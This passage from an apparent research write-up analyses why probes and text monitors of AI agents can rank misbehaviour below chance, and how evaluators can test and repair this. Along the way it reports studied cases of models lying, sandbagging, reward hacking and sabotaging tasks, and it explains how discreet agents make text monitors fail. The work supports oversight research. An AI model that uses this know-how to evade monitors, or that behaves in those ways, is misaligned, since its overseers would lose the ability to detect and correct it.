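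Finally, a model may not use a fact that a probe can read from its activations. In a Gemma model trained by reinforcement learning, Jayabahu pushed the activations along the direction found by the better probe, which turned at most 2 of 1,000 lies into truthful answers. In an instructed Gemma model, the ally-fitted direction changed answers much more, although it was worse for reading the truth.

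### Truth probes and the word "not"

Probes had failed in a similar way three years earlier. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on the activations of Meta's LLaMA 30B, using true and false statements with almost no negations. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
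|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 72.2% | 55.5% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 76.6% | 46.0% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 74.2% | 43.1% |

These figures are accuracies, but because about half of the negated statements were true, 37.3% corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.37 for the probe's yes-or-no answers. The 46.0% could be due to chance, because the negated company set had only 550 statements, but 43.1% would be unusual by chance.

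Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe might confuse with truth, such as "true and commonly believed". Not all of them would make a probe score below chance. A probe for "true and contains no negation" would call every negated statement false and be right half the time. To score below chance on negated statements, a probe would have to detect something more common in the false ones than in the true ones, such as words that belong together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together, so this probe would call "The Earth does not orbit the sun" true.

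Training the probes on affirmative statements from every topic and negated statements about companies raised their accuracy on negated facts to between 52.6% and 60.1%. They no longer did worse than chance, but they were still poor.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, took this failure as their starting point and found two directions that carry information about truth. One works for affirmative and negated statements alike, while the other changes sign when a statement contains a negation. A little algebra shows how this can reverse a probe. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If a probe gives weight a to the general direction and weight b to the one that changes sign, then

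score = a·t + b·t·n

On affirmative statements, the score is (a + b)·t, so all pairs of weights with the same sum do equally well, and training on these statements alone can't determine which weight is larger. On negated statements, the score is (a − b)·t, so the ranking reverses if b is larger than a.

Jayabahu notes a parallel with the game, where the ally or rival takes the place of the negation and the prescribed answer that of the direction that changes sign. This also explains why some probes fitted on allies reversed while others did not, because perfect performance with allies requires only that the two weights have a large enough sum.

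Probes can also learn the right weights. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. As in the ally-rival game, the middle layers were a better place to look for the truth, and probes there usually still gave the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between contexts where the model was truthful and contexts where it was not.

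### Deception probes and prompted lies

A truth probe is meant to recover a fact, whereas a deception probe is meant to detect when the model is deceiving someone. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a common deception probe design on Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, started its response with the same partial factual statement in both cases, and fitted a probe to tell which prompt the model had received.

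On ten sets of deceptive and honest responses, this probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. Its lowest score, 0.374, was on a set in which prompts pressed the model to lie about facts it knew. That set had 84 honest and 125 deceptive responses, so the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.04 and an interval from 0.30 to 0.45. Luck may have exaggerated the reversal, since this is the lowest of ten scores, but the reversal is probably real.

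The probe often flagged harmless fiction as deceptive. In one example, it flagged a truthful answer to a prompt that cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may have learned to classify truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. That could make it perform worse than chance, whereas a probe that only detected pressure to lie would probably score near 0.5, because both honest and deceptive responses came from prompts that applied pressure.

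The choice of training prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC across 2,000 probes, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. A pair of prompts that contrasted inconvenient truths with convenient falsehoods raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. The researchers picked this pair after seeing how 16 candidates performed, but the same pair performed best nine times out of ten when they used only half of the data to choose.

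Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused the 0.374. The labels in that study are different, and the game does not reproduce its data. But Jayabahu did test a similar kind of probe in the game, fitting it to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions and letting the model write its own answers. The label "received a deceptive instruction" and the label "lied" then agree at a rate of

γ = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

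where each d is the share of answers that are lies under that instruction. In one Gemma experiment, the model lied 11.1% of the time under honest instructions and 86.7% under deceptive ones, so the labels agreed on 87.8% of trials. Within the deceptive instructions, Jayabahu then tested whether the probe gave higher scores to actual lies than to answers in which the model disobeyed and told the truth. Only two of the five wordings produced enough of both. The final-layer AUROC was 0.607 on one (95% interval 0.543 to 0.670) and 0.080 on the other (0.048 to 0.113). The second is a clear reversal, from a probe that could tell honest instructions from deceptive ones with an AUROC of 0.867 on the same wording.

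Most failures of deception probes are less severe. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) fitted a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on sandbagging, where it scored 0.606. A probe fitted on sandbagging data scored 0.869, so the activations contained information that the first probe had missed. Restricting the first probe to about 14 well-chosen directions raised its score by 0.23, but choosing them required labelled sandbagging examples.

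A stand-in can also be too narrow. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. A probe for falsehood has nothing to detect in such statements, so the result would be missed detections rather than a reversal.

### From probes to text monitors

A text monitor could rely on a stand-in too. In many test sets, misbehaving agents write incriminating things and honest agents don't, so "sounds incriminating" and "is misbehaving" are almost the same label. If misbehaving agents later become discreet while honest ones openly discuss the shortcuts they reject, the two labels will stop matching, and honest agents may sound more incriminating than misbehaving ones. This is an inference, as none of the experiments above shows a text monitor reversing because of aliasing in its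 training data.

The agreement rate γ is the share of transcripts for which the labels "misbehaving" and "sounds incriminating" match. Let p be the share of misbehaving transcripts that sound incriminating and q the share of honest ones that do. With equal numbers of misbehaving and honest transcripts, γ = ½ [p + (1 − q)]. A monitor that flags exactly the transcripts that sound incriminating has an AUROC of γ, so its score falls as the labels agree less often, even if it recognises incriminating text as well as before.

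In every rival trial of the game, the prescribed answer was the opposite of the truth. Such exact opposition is much less likely in real transcripts, where many honest and misbehaving agents will write equally bland text. Pairs of honest and misbehaving transcripts that look alike pull AUROC towards 0.5, so a text monitor is unlikely to score anywhere near 0.006.

The argument applies most directly to text classifiers trained on labelled transcripts. In the experiment with borrowed reasoning, Ferreira and colleagues' trained monitor had learned to detect a mismatch between reasoning and answer as a stand-in for reliance on a hint. A prompted language model is not trained on such labels, but developers still use labelled examples to choose its prompt and threshold. If suspicious wording and misbehaviour always occur together in those examples, a prompt for detecting suspicious wording will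 seem as good as one for detecting misbehaviour.

The monitor's prompt can also supply the stand-in, as its description of ordinary reasoning may have done with GLM-5.1's harmless hidden directives.

The finding that the truth was still recoverable applies less well to text monitors. In the game, the secret bit was in the prompt and remained in the activations whatever the model answered. A text monitor can use only what the agent writes, and if its AUROC has fallen to about 0.5, that text may no longer contain anything to recover.

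Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared both kinds of detector on 13 models trained to lie. The detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. A language model that read the chain of thought did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, equal to the AUROC of its flag. But Cooney had used the chain of thought to confirm what each model believed, and notes that this favoured models whose beliefs were readable there. In the test, models that lied therefore tended to have a readable contrary belief, so the 0.82 is little evidence of how well this method works on models that lie without revealing their beliefs in their reasoning.

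## Telling a real reversal from a measurement error

A monitor's AUROC can be below 0.5 even when its ranking hasn't reversed. The test may have too few cases, the monitor may have left some of them unscored, or someone may have mixed up the labels. It makes sense to check for sampling error first, because that requires only the AUROC and the number of cases in each class.

### Sampling error

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error (SE) of an AUROC. Let A be the AUROC, m the number of misbehaving cases and n the number of honest ones. Then

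SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)

Q₁ is the probability that two random misbehaving cases both score higher than a random honest one. Q₂ is the probability that one random misbehaving case scores higher than two random honest ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

For an AUROC of 0.40, Q₁ is 0.25 and Q₂ is about 0.229. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side.

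| Cases in each class | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.073 | 0.26 to 0.54 |
| 62 | 0.051 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.028 | 0.34 to 0.46 |
| 800 | 0.014 | 0.37 to 0.43 |

With 30 cases per class, a monitor that is slightly better than chance could easily score an AUROC of 0.40. It takes about 62 cases per class for the confidence interval around 0.40 to exclude 0.5. Slight reversals are hard to establish because halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. An AUROC of 0.45 would need about 250 cases per class.

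Having many honest transcripts can't fully make up for having too few misbehaving ones. With 20 misbehaving and 500 honest transcripts, the interval around 0.40 runs from 0.28 to 0.52.

The two approximations assume a particular shape for the score distributions. DeLong's method avoids this assumption by using the individual scores. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* compares the two methods on 40 sets of results from a molecular docking program and finds close agreement. They differ most in the two sets with only 8 and 16 positive cases. Samples that small also need a multiplier larger than 1.96.

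For a yes-or-no flag, most pairs of cases are ties, which the formula doesn't allow for. The usual error for a difference between two proportions works better:

SE = ½ √[TPR(1 − TPR)/m + FPR(1 − FPR)/n]

Suppose a monitor flags 5% of 200 misbehaving transcripts and 9% of 200 honest ones. Its flag has an AUROC of 0.48, with an interval from 0.455 to 0.505. The interval includes 0.5, which is chance level, so even this test doesn't quite establish a reversal.

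To establish a reversal, test whether the monitor's AUROC after the change is below 0.5. A fall from 0.95 to 0.45 may be highly significant, but that proves only that the monitor got worse, not that it is worse than chance. If the same transcripts appear before and after a rewrite, the fall should be tested with a paired test, which Hanley and McNeil describe as much more powerful than treating the two sets as independent.

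### Related transcripts and repeated tests

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, a meta-analysis, notes that it may understate the uncertainty when several lesions come from one patient. Several transcripts of the same task create the same problem, because an oddity of the task affects all of them.

If each task contributes k transcripts to one class and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of cases is roughly the actual number divided by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With ten transcripts per task and a correlation of 0.3, 200 transcripts count as about 54 independent ones. The interval around 0.40 widens from 0.34–0.46 to 0.29–0.51, which includes chance.

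A more direct solution is to resample by task. The evaluator draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps every transcript from each task drawn, and recomputes the AUROC. The evaluator repeats this 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the 95% confidence interval.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used this method with whole agent runs as the unit. The study tested probes and text monitors on agents given an ordinary task and, in half the runs, a hidden side task as well. The detectors scored every step. For one small agent, Nemotron-3 Nano, four probes had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.60 when the agent's earlier reasoning stayed in the text. The intervals for two of these probes included 0.5, even though the test had more than 25,000 honest steps.

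Resampling runs may still understate the uncertainty, because the runs came from only 14 scenarios, with 50 runs each. To estimate how a detector would do on new scenarios, it is better to resample the scenarios.

Testing many combinations of model, prompt and dataset raises the chance of a false reversal. If a monitor performs at chance on 20 independent combinations, the probability that at least one 95% interval falls entirely below 0.5 is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error allowance by the number of combinations, which widens each interval.

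Two of the reversals described earlier were the lowest of several results, and both remain below chance after this correction. GLM-5.1's score on harmless directives, 0.377, was the lowest of eight models, and its corrected interval is 0.29 to 0.47. The deception probe scored 0.374 on the worst of ten datasets, with a corrected interval of 0.26 to 0.49. Neither interval accounts for related transcripts, and doing so could widen the second enough to include 0.5.

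### Steps the monitor refused to score

A monitor doesn't always return a score, and how an evaluator fills in the missing scores can determine whether the AUROC falls above or below 0.5. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 as one of their text monitors. It read the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasoning, and rated each step from 0 to 100. On 21,720 steps by Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model, the monitor returned 18,286 scores and 3,434 refusals.

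The refusals came from Anthropic's safety filter, and most cited its policy on cyber content. Sabotage by a coding agent can look like a cyberattack, so the filter blocked about half of the misbehaving steps but only about 5% of the honest ones. When the researchers counted refused steps as unflagged, Opus 5.5 scored at or below chance.

The arithmetic shows why. Let r be the share of misbehaving steps that the monitor refuses, s the share of honest steps that it refuses, and A its AUROC on the steps it does score. If every refused step ranks below every scored one, then

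AUROC = (1 − r)(1 − s)A + (1 − r)s + ½rs

With r at 0.5 and s at 0.05, a monitor that ranks its scored steps perfectly gets only 0.51. One with an AUROC of 0.95 on those steps gets 0.49. The result depends almost entirely on the treatment of refusals:

| Treatment of refused steps | AUROC when A = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Lowest suspicion | 0.49 |
| Left out | 0.95 |
| Highest suspicion | 0.94 |

(Honest steps that receive a score of 0 would tie with the refused ones and raise the first figure.)

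Leaving out the refused steps gives the best result, but the monitor is then tested on only half of the misbehaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead gave refusals the highest score, since a refusal was a sign of sabotage. But refusals also made up 4.8% of the honest steps, so no threshold could keep false alarms to 1% or 2%.

Whether 0.49 is a measurement error depends on what the deployed system does with a refused step. If the system lets the step through, the monitor really does perform no better than chance. If it blocks the step or calls a person, 0.94 is the relevant figure.

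Gaps can also fall mainly on honest runs. When Nemotron-3 Ultra, another agent in the study, monitored its own steps, 228 of them were too long for it to read. All 228 came from honest runs, and the researchers left them out.

An evaluator should therefore count the missing scores in each class and compute the AUROC under all three treatments. If it falls below 0.5 under only one of them, that result reflects how the missing scores are split between the classes and is weak evidence of how the monitor ranks the text it reads.

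### Wrong labels and wrong signs

Random labelling mistakes can hide a reversal, but they almost never create one. Let u be the share of cases labelled misbehaving that were honest, and v the share of cases labelled honest that involved misbehaviour. If the mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's scores,

measured AUROC − ½ = (1 − u − v)(true AUROC − ½)

If 10% of the examples under each label are mislabeled, a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.82. Label errors move the measured value across 0.5 only if the error rates for the two labels add up to more than 100%, which would mean the labels are worse than random.

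Hollinsworth and colleagues checked their labels by having Claude Haiku 5.5 label steps again. It had originally labelled each step without seeing the rest of the run. It kept at least 95% of its labels when given the same request, but with the full transcript it kept 83% on a representative sample and 52% on steps chosen to be difficult. Most of the changes were to steps it had called undecidable. The samples contained unusually many doubtful steps, and after the researchers reweighted to correct for this, labels made with the agent's reasoning matched the originals on 97.3% of steps. Errors that rare couldn't make a good monitor look worse than chance unless they correlated closely with the monitor's scores.

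A sign error is more dangerous because it affects every case, turning an AUROC of 0.90 into 0.10. It is also easy to make. For example, the probes in the FIBS study read the model's activations after a follow-up question. A deceptive model would lie by answering yes to "Did you respond truthfully?" but no to "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" Code that treated yes as the lie for both questions would reverse every score for the second question. Running the same code on the original transcripts should expose the mistake, since the monitor is known to work there.

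### Three checks from an audit of image detectors

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, give a good example of how to rule out a sign error. One of the detectors they audited adds random noise to a picture and measures how much a vision model's representation of it changes. The detector assumes that the representation changes less for real photographs than for generated images. Zhou and Wang tested it on 800 photographs and 100 images from each of seven generators.

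At a medium noise level, the detector had a pooled AUROC of 0.692. It scored 0.931 on images from BigGAN, but 0.408 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.445 on Wukong, a related generator. The researchers checked for a bug in three ways before concluding that the ranking had reversed for those two generators.

They first noted that the reversal was selective. One formula produced every score, so a sign error would have reversed all seven generators together.

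They then compared average scores without computing any AUROC. The average similarity between a photograph and its noisy version was 0.9465. Stable Diffusion images averaged 0.9568 and Wukong images 0.9531, so both changed less than the photographs. The other five generators each averaged below 0.9465. In all 21 combinations of the seven generators and three noise levels, the order of the averages correctly predicted whether the AUROC was above or below 0.5.

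Finally, they reran the scoring using a separate script with fresh noise, and the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.989. An independent implementation of the AUROC reproduced every value. They also saved all the images in the same format to rule out an effect of file compression, and the two low scores barely changed.

These checks are strong evidence against a coding error, but they don't rule out sampling error. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives Stable Diffusion's AUROC a confidence interval of about 0.35 to 0.46, which still excludes 0.5 after correcting for the comparison of seven generators. The interval for Wukong is about 0.39 to just over 0.50, so its reversal at this noise level could be due to chance. But its AUROC of 0.169 at the highest noise level is far too low for chance to explain.

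The noise level also affected whether scores were above or below chance. On the same images, all seven generators scored above 0.5 at the lowest setting, and six of the seven scored below it at the highest. Someone who finds a monitor performing below chance should therefore check that its own settings haven't changed before attributing the result to a change in the text.

The same checks apply to text monitors. An evaluator can see whether the reversal is confined to certain agents or tasks, compare the average scores of the two classes, and have someone else recompute the AUROC from the raw scores. Comparing medians also helps, because a few extreme scores can distort an average. None of these checks would catch transcripts that were mislabeled from the start, since every check would use the same labels.

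### Cross-validation that pushes scores below chance

Researchers who fit a probe or classifier to a small dataset often use leave-one-out cross-validation. They fit the detector to every case but one, score the case they left out, and repeat until every case has a score. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe’er and Korem, 2025) shows that an AUROC computed from these pooled scores is biased downwards.

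Suppose a detector is tested by leave-one-out cross-validation on 50 misbehaving and 50 honest transcripts. When the held-out transcript is misbehaving, 49 of the 99 training transcripts are misbehaving, or 49.5%. When it is honest, 50 of the 99 are misbehaving, or 50.5%. A detector that has learned nothing from the text tends to predict the average of its training labels, so it gives every misbehaving transcript 0.495 and every honest one 0.505, for an AUROC of exactly 0.

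Real detectors are less extreme, but the bias can still be large. On random data, where a fair test would give 0.5, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23, while random forests and a nearest-neighbour method both averaged 0.48. Logistic regression is the usual way to fit a linear probe, so the score of a probe with no information could look like a clear reversal.

The remedy is to remove one random training case of the opposite class each time a case is left out. In the example, every training set then has 49 cases of each class, and the average prediction no longer depends on which case is missing. On random data, this brought logistic regression back to about 0.5. Across 49 real datasets, several models had an AUROC of 0 under ordinary leave-one-out testing, but none scored below 0.4 after rebalancing.

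Leaving out larger groups reduces the bias but removes it only if every group has the same mix of classes as the whole dataset. When Austin and colleagues left out five cases at a time, the bias disappeared if 20% of the cases were positive, since each group could contain exactly one positive case, but persisted if 10% were positive.

This problem doesn't affect a language model that scores transcripts from a fixed prompt, or a probe that stays frozen during the test. It can affect a detector that is refitted, and it is separate from the apparent reversals that refitting on narrow data can cause.

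### Finding out which transcripts the monitor misranks

If the AUROC is still low after these checks, the next step is to compute it separately for each writing style, length band, agent and experimental condition. If the monitor ranks well within every group, the reversal comes from pooling, as in the earlier example of verbose and terse transcripts. A pooled AUROC above chance can also hide a reversed group, as the image detector's 0.692 did. Each group needs enough cases of both classes, since 30 of each would give a confidence interval almost 0.3 wide.

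Transcript length is worth testing separately because it often differs between the classes. An evaluator can use word count in place of the monitor's score and compute its AUROC. If word count alone gives 0.30 and the monitor gives 0.32, the monitor may be responding mostly to length. Comparing transcripts of similar length would then show whether the monitor still ranks one class above the other.

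For more detail, the evaluator plots four score distributions, for honest and misbehaving transcripts before and after the change, and checks which ones shifted.

| Pattern in the scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both classes moved by the same amount | A threshold failure, with AUROC almost unchanged |
| Misbehaving scores fell and honest ones stayed put | Misbehaving agents stopped writing the cues |
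| Honest scores rose | Honest agents began writing things the monitor treats as suspicious |
| One class has a new spike at 0 | Refusals or overlong transcripts |
| Each class has two separate peaks | Two styles or environments in one pool |

Several of these can happen at once. If the change was a rewrite of existing transcripts, the evaluator can also subtract each transcript's old score from its new one to measure the rewrite's effect on each class's scores without the variation between transcripts.

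### Shuffled evidence

A monitor usually reads more than the text that changed. It may also see the task, the user's request or a list of possible answers, and it can produce a ranking from these alone. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* measures this effect with a shuffled-evidence control.

The monitors in that study try to pick the true account of a conversation from a set that also contains copies with one or two claims changed. Their evidence is the transcript, an activation, or an explanation that another model wrote from the activation. In the control, each monitor sees the same set of accounts with evidence from a different conversation. A monitor that relied only on its evidence should then score 0.5. The control scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.70 because the true account and the edited ones differ in ways unrelated to the evidence.

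The study calls this score the monitor's floor. It reports how much of the distance from the floor to a perfect score the real evidence covers:

gain = (AUROC − floor) / (1 − floor)

Four of its results show how misleading the raw AUROC can be. The "reconstructor" monitors compare accounts by using a network trained to turn explanations back into activations.

| Monitor and evidence | True account | AUROC | Floor | Gain |
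|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, transcript | Original wording | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |
| Outside reconstructor, explanation | Original wording | 0.445 | 0.323 | 18.1% |
| Outside reconstructor, explanation | Paraphrased | 0.721 | 0.699 | 7.3% |
| Own reconstructor, activation | Paraphrased | 0.414 | 0.400 | 2.4% |

The score of 0.414 does not show a real reversal. The backwards ranking came from the wording of the line-up, and the monitor did about as badly with evidence from the wrong conversation (p = 0.41 for the difference). The score of 0.445 is also below chance, but the right evidence clearly improved it. The evidence contributed almost nothing to the score of 0.721, the best of any monitor that didn't read the transcript.

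The same control can work for a monitor of agents. The evaluator keeps each task description and label, replaces the reasoning with reasoning from another randomly chosen run, and recomputes the AUROC. If the AUROC stays at 0.40, the backwards ranking comes from the tasks. If it returns to 0.5, the ranking depends on the reasoning. Linzmayer and Elhadad's question-only check, which scored well below chance, shows that the first outcome is possible.

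The swap has to cover both classes. Otherwise the mismatches it creates could themselves separate the classes, as in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment with borrowed reasoning.

A score that doesn't change could also mean that the monitor ignores the reasoning. The line-up study checked for this by planting an obvious signal in the evidence and confirming that its language-model monitors responded. For an agent monitor, the evaluator could insert a plain confession into a few transcripts and see whether those transcripts' scores rise.

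### What an operator can notice without labels

All of these checks except counting missing scores require labels, and even that count needs labels to show which class the missing scores belong to. Operators usually have no labels in day-to-day use. They can still see drifting average scores, fewer flags, more refusals or shorter transcripts, and any of these is a good reason to suspect that the monitor no longer works as it did.

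The overall flag rate doesn't show whether a monitor ranks misbehaving runs above or below honest ones. Suppose 10% of runs involve misbehaviour. A monitor that flags 45% of those and 5% of honest runs flags 9% of all runs. A monitor that flags no misbehaving runs and 10% of honest ones also flags 9%. The operator sees the same flag rate in both cases, but the first monitor's flags have an AUROC of 0.70 and the second's have an AUROC of 0.45, which is worse than chance.

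The distribution of scores alone can't reveal a reversal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs involve misbehaviour. The AUROC is 1 if those 100 runs have the highest scores and 0 if they have the lowest. Both cases can produce the same 1,000 scores, so no statistic computed from the scores alone can distinguish a perfect monitor from a completely reversed one. A stable distribution doesn't rule out a reversal either, because the two classes could have swapped places within it.

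A second monitor can show that two rankings disagree, but the operator needs an independent behavioural check on some of the runs to learn which is right. If 10% of runs involve misbehaviour and the runs are independent, the operator needs a random sample of roughly 300 runs to distinguish an AUROC of 0.40 from chance.

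## Whether a reversed monitor can be repaired

If a monitor usually ranks misbehaving transcripts below honest ones, the obvious remedy is to reverse its scores. This corrects every pair of transcripts the monitor ranked wrongly, misranks every pair it ranked correctly, and leaves ties unchanged, so an AUROC of a becomes 1 − a.

Fawcett's 2006 introduction to ROC analysis makes this point about classifiers in general. Flach and Wu (2005), in *Repairing concavities in ROC curves*, developed a more selective method. It finds a stretch of the curve that dips below the straight line between two other points, and reverses the ranking only for scores in that stretch. They tested it on 23 standard datasets. With naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, the method significantly improved performance on more than half of the datasets and reduced it on one. It needs labelled validation data to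 find the faulty stretch, and it works only if later cases resemble that data.

### How many alarms would be right

The monitor described earlier catches 4% of cheating agents and flags 30% of honest ones. Flipping its verdicts raises the AUROC of the flag from 0.37 to 0.63. The flipped monitor catches 96% of cheating agents, but it also flags 70% of honest ones.

The share of alarms that are right, called precision, depends on how common misbehaviour is. If π is the share of transcripts that involve misbehaviour, then

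precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

Suppose π, the share of transcripts that contain misbehavior, is 1%. Among 10,000 transcripts, the flipped monitor flags 96 of the 100 with misbehavior and 6,930 of the 9,900 honest ones, so about 1.4% of its alarms are right. If it flagged every transcript, 1% would be right. A reviewer who picked the same number of transcripts at random would find about 70 of the 100 with misbehavior.

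A rate of 1% is plausible for some agents. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 coding runs by a small Qwen model when the prompt did not encourage them.

Even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors of agents that follow instructions planted by an attacker. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct. That figure would be 11.7% if all the other sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

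A stricter threshold helps a flipped monitor only if the original monitor strongly ranked honest transcripts above misbehaving ones. In the first worked example of a reversal, misbehaving transcripts scored 35 on average and honest ones 40, and flipping the scores gives an AUROC of 0.59. At a threshold that flags 5% of honest transcripts, the flipped monitor catches about 9% of misbehaving ones. If 1% of all transcripts are misbehaving, only about 2% of those it flags are.

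### What flipping needs

An operator has to know that the ranking has reversed, which takes labelled examples of misbehaviour from the changed text. If 1% of transcripts involve misbehaviour, showing that an AUROC of 0.40 is below chance takes a random sample of about 2,700 transcripts. If 10% do, it takes about 300. An operator with that many labelled cases has other options, including refitting the monitor.

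Flipping a monitor's scores also works only if its ranking is backwards everywhere it will run. Abbasi and colleagues describe a cue that changes direction between datasets. In AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark, short tool results were a sign of hijacking. In AgentDojo, hijacked sessions had slightly longer results than honest ones, and average length alone had an AUROC of 0.558. A flip that suited one benchmark would be wrong for the other.

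Finally, flipping a monitor's scores works only if the agent's writing doesn't change again. A flipped monitor gives its lowest scores to the text that the original scored highest, so an agent that openly wrote "Let's hack" would look innocent. A new version of the agent might well write like this. If a developer used the flipped score as a training penalty, training would favour suspicious-sounding text, whether or not the agent misbehaved.

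### One flip for a mixed pool

Operators often monitor several agents at once, and a change may affect only some of them. Suppose 80% of the transcripts showing misbehaviour and 80% of the honest ones have changed. On the changed transcripts, the monitor catches 4% of misbehaviour and flags 30% of honest work. On the rest, it still catches 90% and flags 10%.

| Treatment | Misbehaving flagged | Honest flagged | AUROC of the flag | Alarms that are right, at 1% misbehaviour |
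|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the monitor alone | 21% | 26% | 0.48 | 0.8% |
| Flip everything | 79% | 74% | 0.52 | 1.1% |
| Flip only the changed transcripts | 95% | 58% | 0.68 | 1.6% |
| Ignore the monitor on changed transcripts | 18% | 2% | 0.58 | 8.3% |

Flipping the monitor's scores on every transcript lifts the pooled AUROC to just above chance, but it makes the monitor worse than chance on the unchanged transcripts, where it still worked. The catch rate there falls from 90% to 10%, and the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 90%. If only 20% of transcripts had changed, the pooled AUROC would be 0.79, and flipping every score would lower it to 0.21.

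Flipping the monitor's scores on only the changed transcripts gives the best AUROC, but most of its alarms are still false. Ignoring the monitor on those transcripts makes its alarms several times more reliable, but leaves 82% of the misbehaviour for some other check to catch.

### Alternatives to flipping

| Remedy | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Recent honest runs, plus labelled misbehaviour to measure the catch rate | The ranking has collapsed or reversed |
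| Score each style separately | A way to identify the style, and both classes in each style | The ranking is backwards within a style |
| Refit on old and new text | Labelled examples of both classes from before and after the change | The new text contains no cues, or the agent changes again |
| Add a second channel | Access to the channel, and usually labels for fitting | The second channel fails on new tasks or under the same training |
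| Check behaviour independently | Tests or other evidence of what the agent did | The misbehaviour leaves no trace that the check covers |

Developers can also change the agent instead of the monitor. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, for example, reward description training made hacks easier to detect but caused false alarms on correctly trained models.

### New thresholds and separate styles

A new threshold is enough when the monitor's ranking still holds, as it did on older responses when Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor stopped raising alarms. Choosing a threshold without labels is hard. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on a kind of work, such as banking or coding, that was missing from the detectors' training data. One detector's false positive rate rose to between 50% and 72%. The researchers then picked a threshold that reproduced the old alert rate on 200 unlabelled sessions, which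 lowered the average false positive rate to between 22% and 31%.

Another detector did worse, catching only 12% to 27% of hijacked sessions after the reset in a later calculation that assumed 2% of sessions were hijacked. Its AUROC had fallen to between 0.64 and 0.74 on the new kinds of work, and changing the threshold cannot fix that because it does not change how the detector ranks sessions.

Subtracting each style's average score can repair a reversal caused by pooling styles, and it needs no labels if misbehaviour is rare. In the earlier pool of verbose and terse transcripts, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.19 overall and 1.0 within each style. Flipping its scores would raise the overall AUROC to 0.81 but lower it to 0 within each style. With misbehaviour at 1%, the average scores are about 60 for verbose text and 11 for terse text. After subtraction, honest transcripts score between −1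 and 0 and those with misbehaviour score between 9 and 10, so the ranking is perfect.

This correction discards any evidence in the writing style itself. If all misbehaving agents wrote tersely and all honest agents wrote verbosely, terseness would be the best evidence available, and subtracting the averages would remove it.

### Refitting on the changed text

Refitting works when the classes can still be separated in the changed material. Jayabahu's probes recovered the secret bit once fitted on both allies and rivals. In Yoo and Skapars's two insider-trading scenarios, fitting a probe on the scenario itself also raised AUROC, from 0.874 to 0.936 in one and from 0.706 to 0.950 in the other.

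A retrained detector may still learn another proxy for the behaviour it is meant to detect. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift fell to chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52. When they trained a word-counting detector on AgentDojo instead, its AUROC rose from 0.520 to 0.996. But a rule that only searched for five fixed phrases from the benchmark's attacks scored 0.998. The retrained detector had mostly learned to recognise the planted text, which also appeared in sessions where the attack failed.

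Badly chosen labels can create a reversal. Jiang and colleagues trained seven detectors to find successful cheating, which they defined as taking a shortcut that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. This definition put unsuccessful attempts in the same class as honest work. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, most attempts were unsuccessful, so the detectors learned to treat many signs of cheating as signs of honesty. Six of the seven, including two that read only text, then rated attempted cheating as much less suspicious than other work, with AUROCs between 0.13 and 0.33. When the researchers labelled every attempt as cheating, all seven had AUROCs of at least 0.94.

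The repair may also be temporary. The retrained probe that Wong and colleagues used as a penalty had been trained on examples of hacking from three training runs. Its scores held steady when they repeated those runs but drifted on seven new ones, which differed mainly in the order of the training data.

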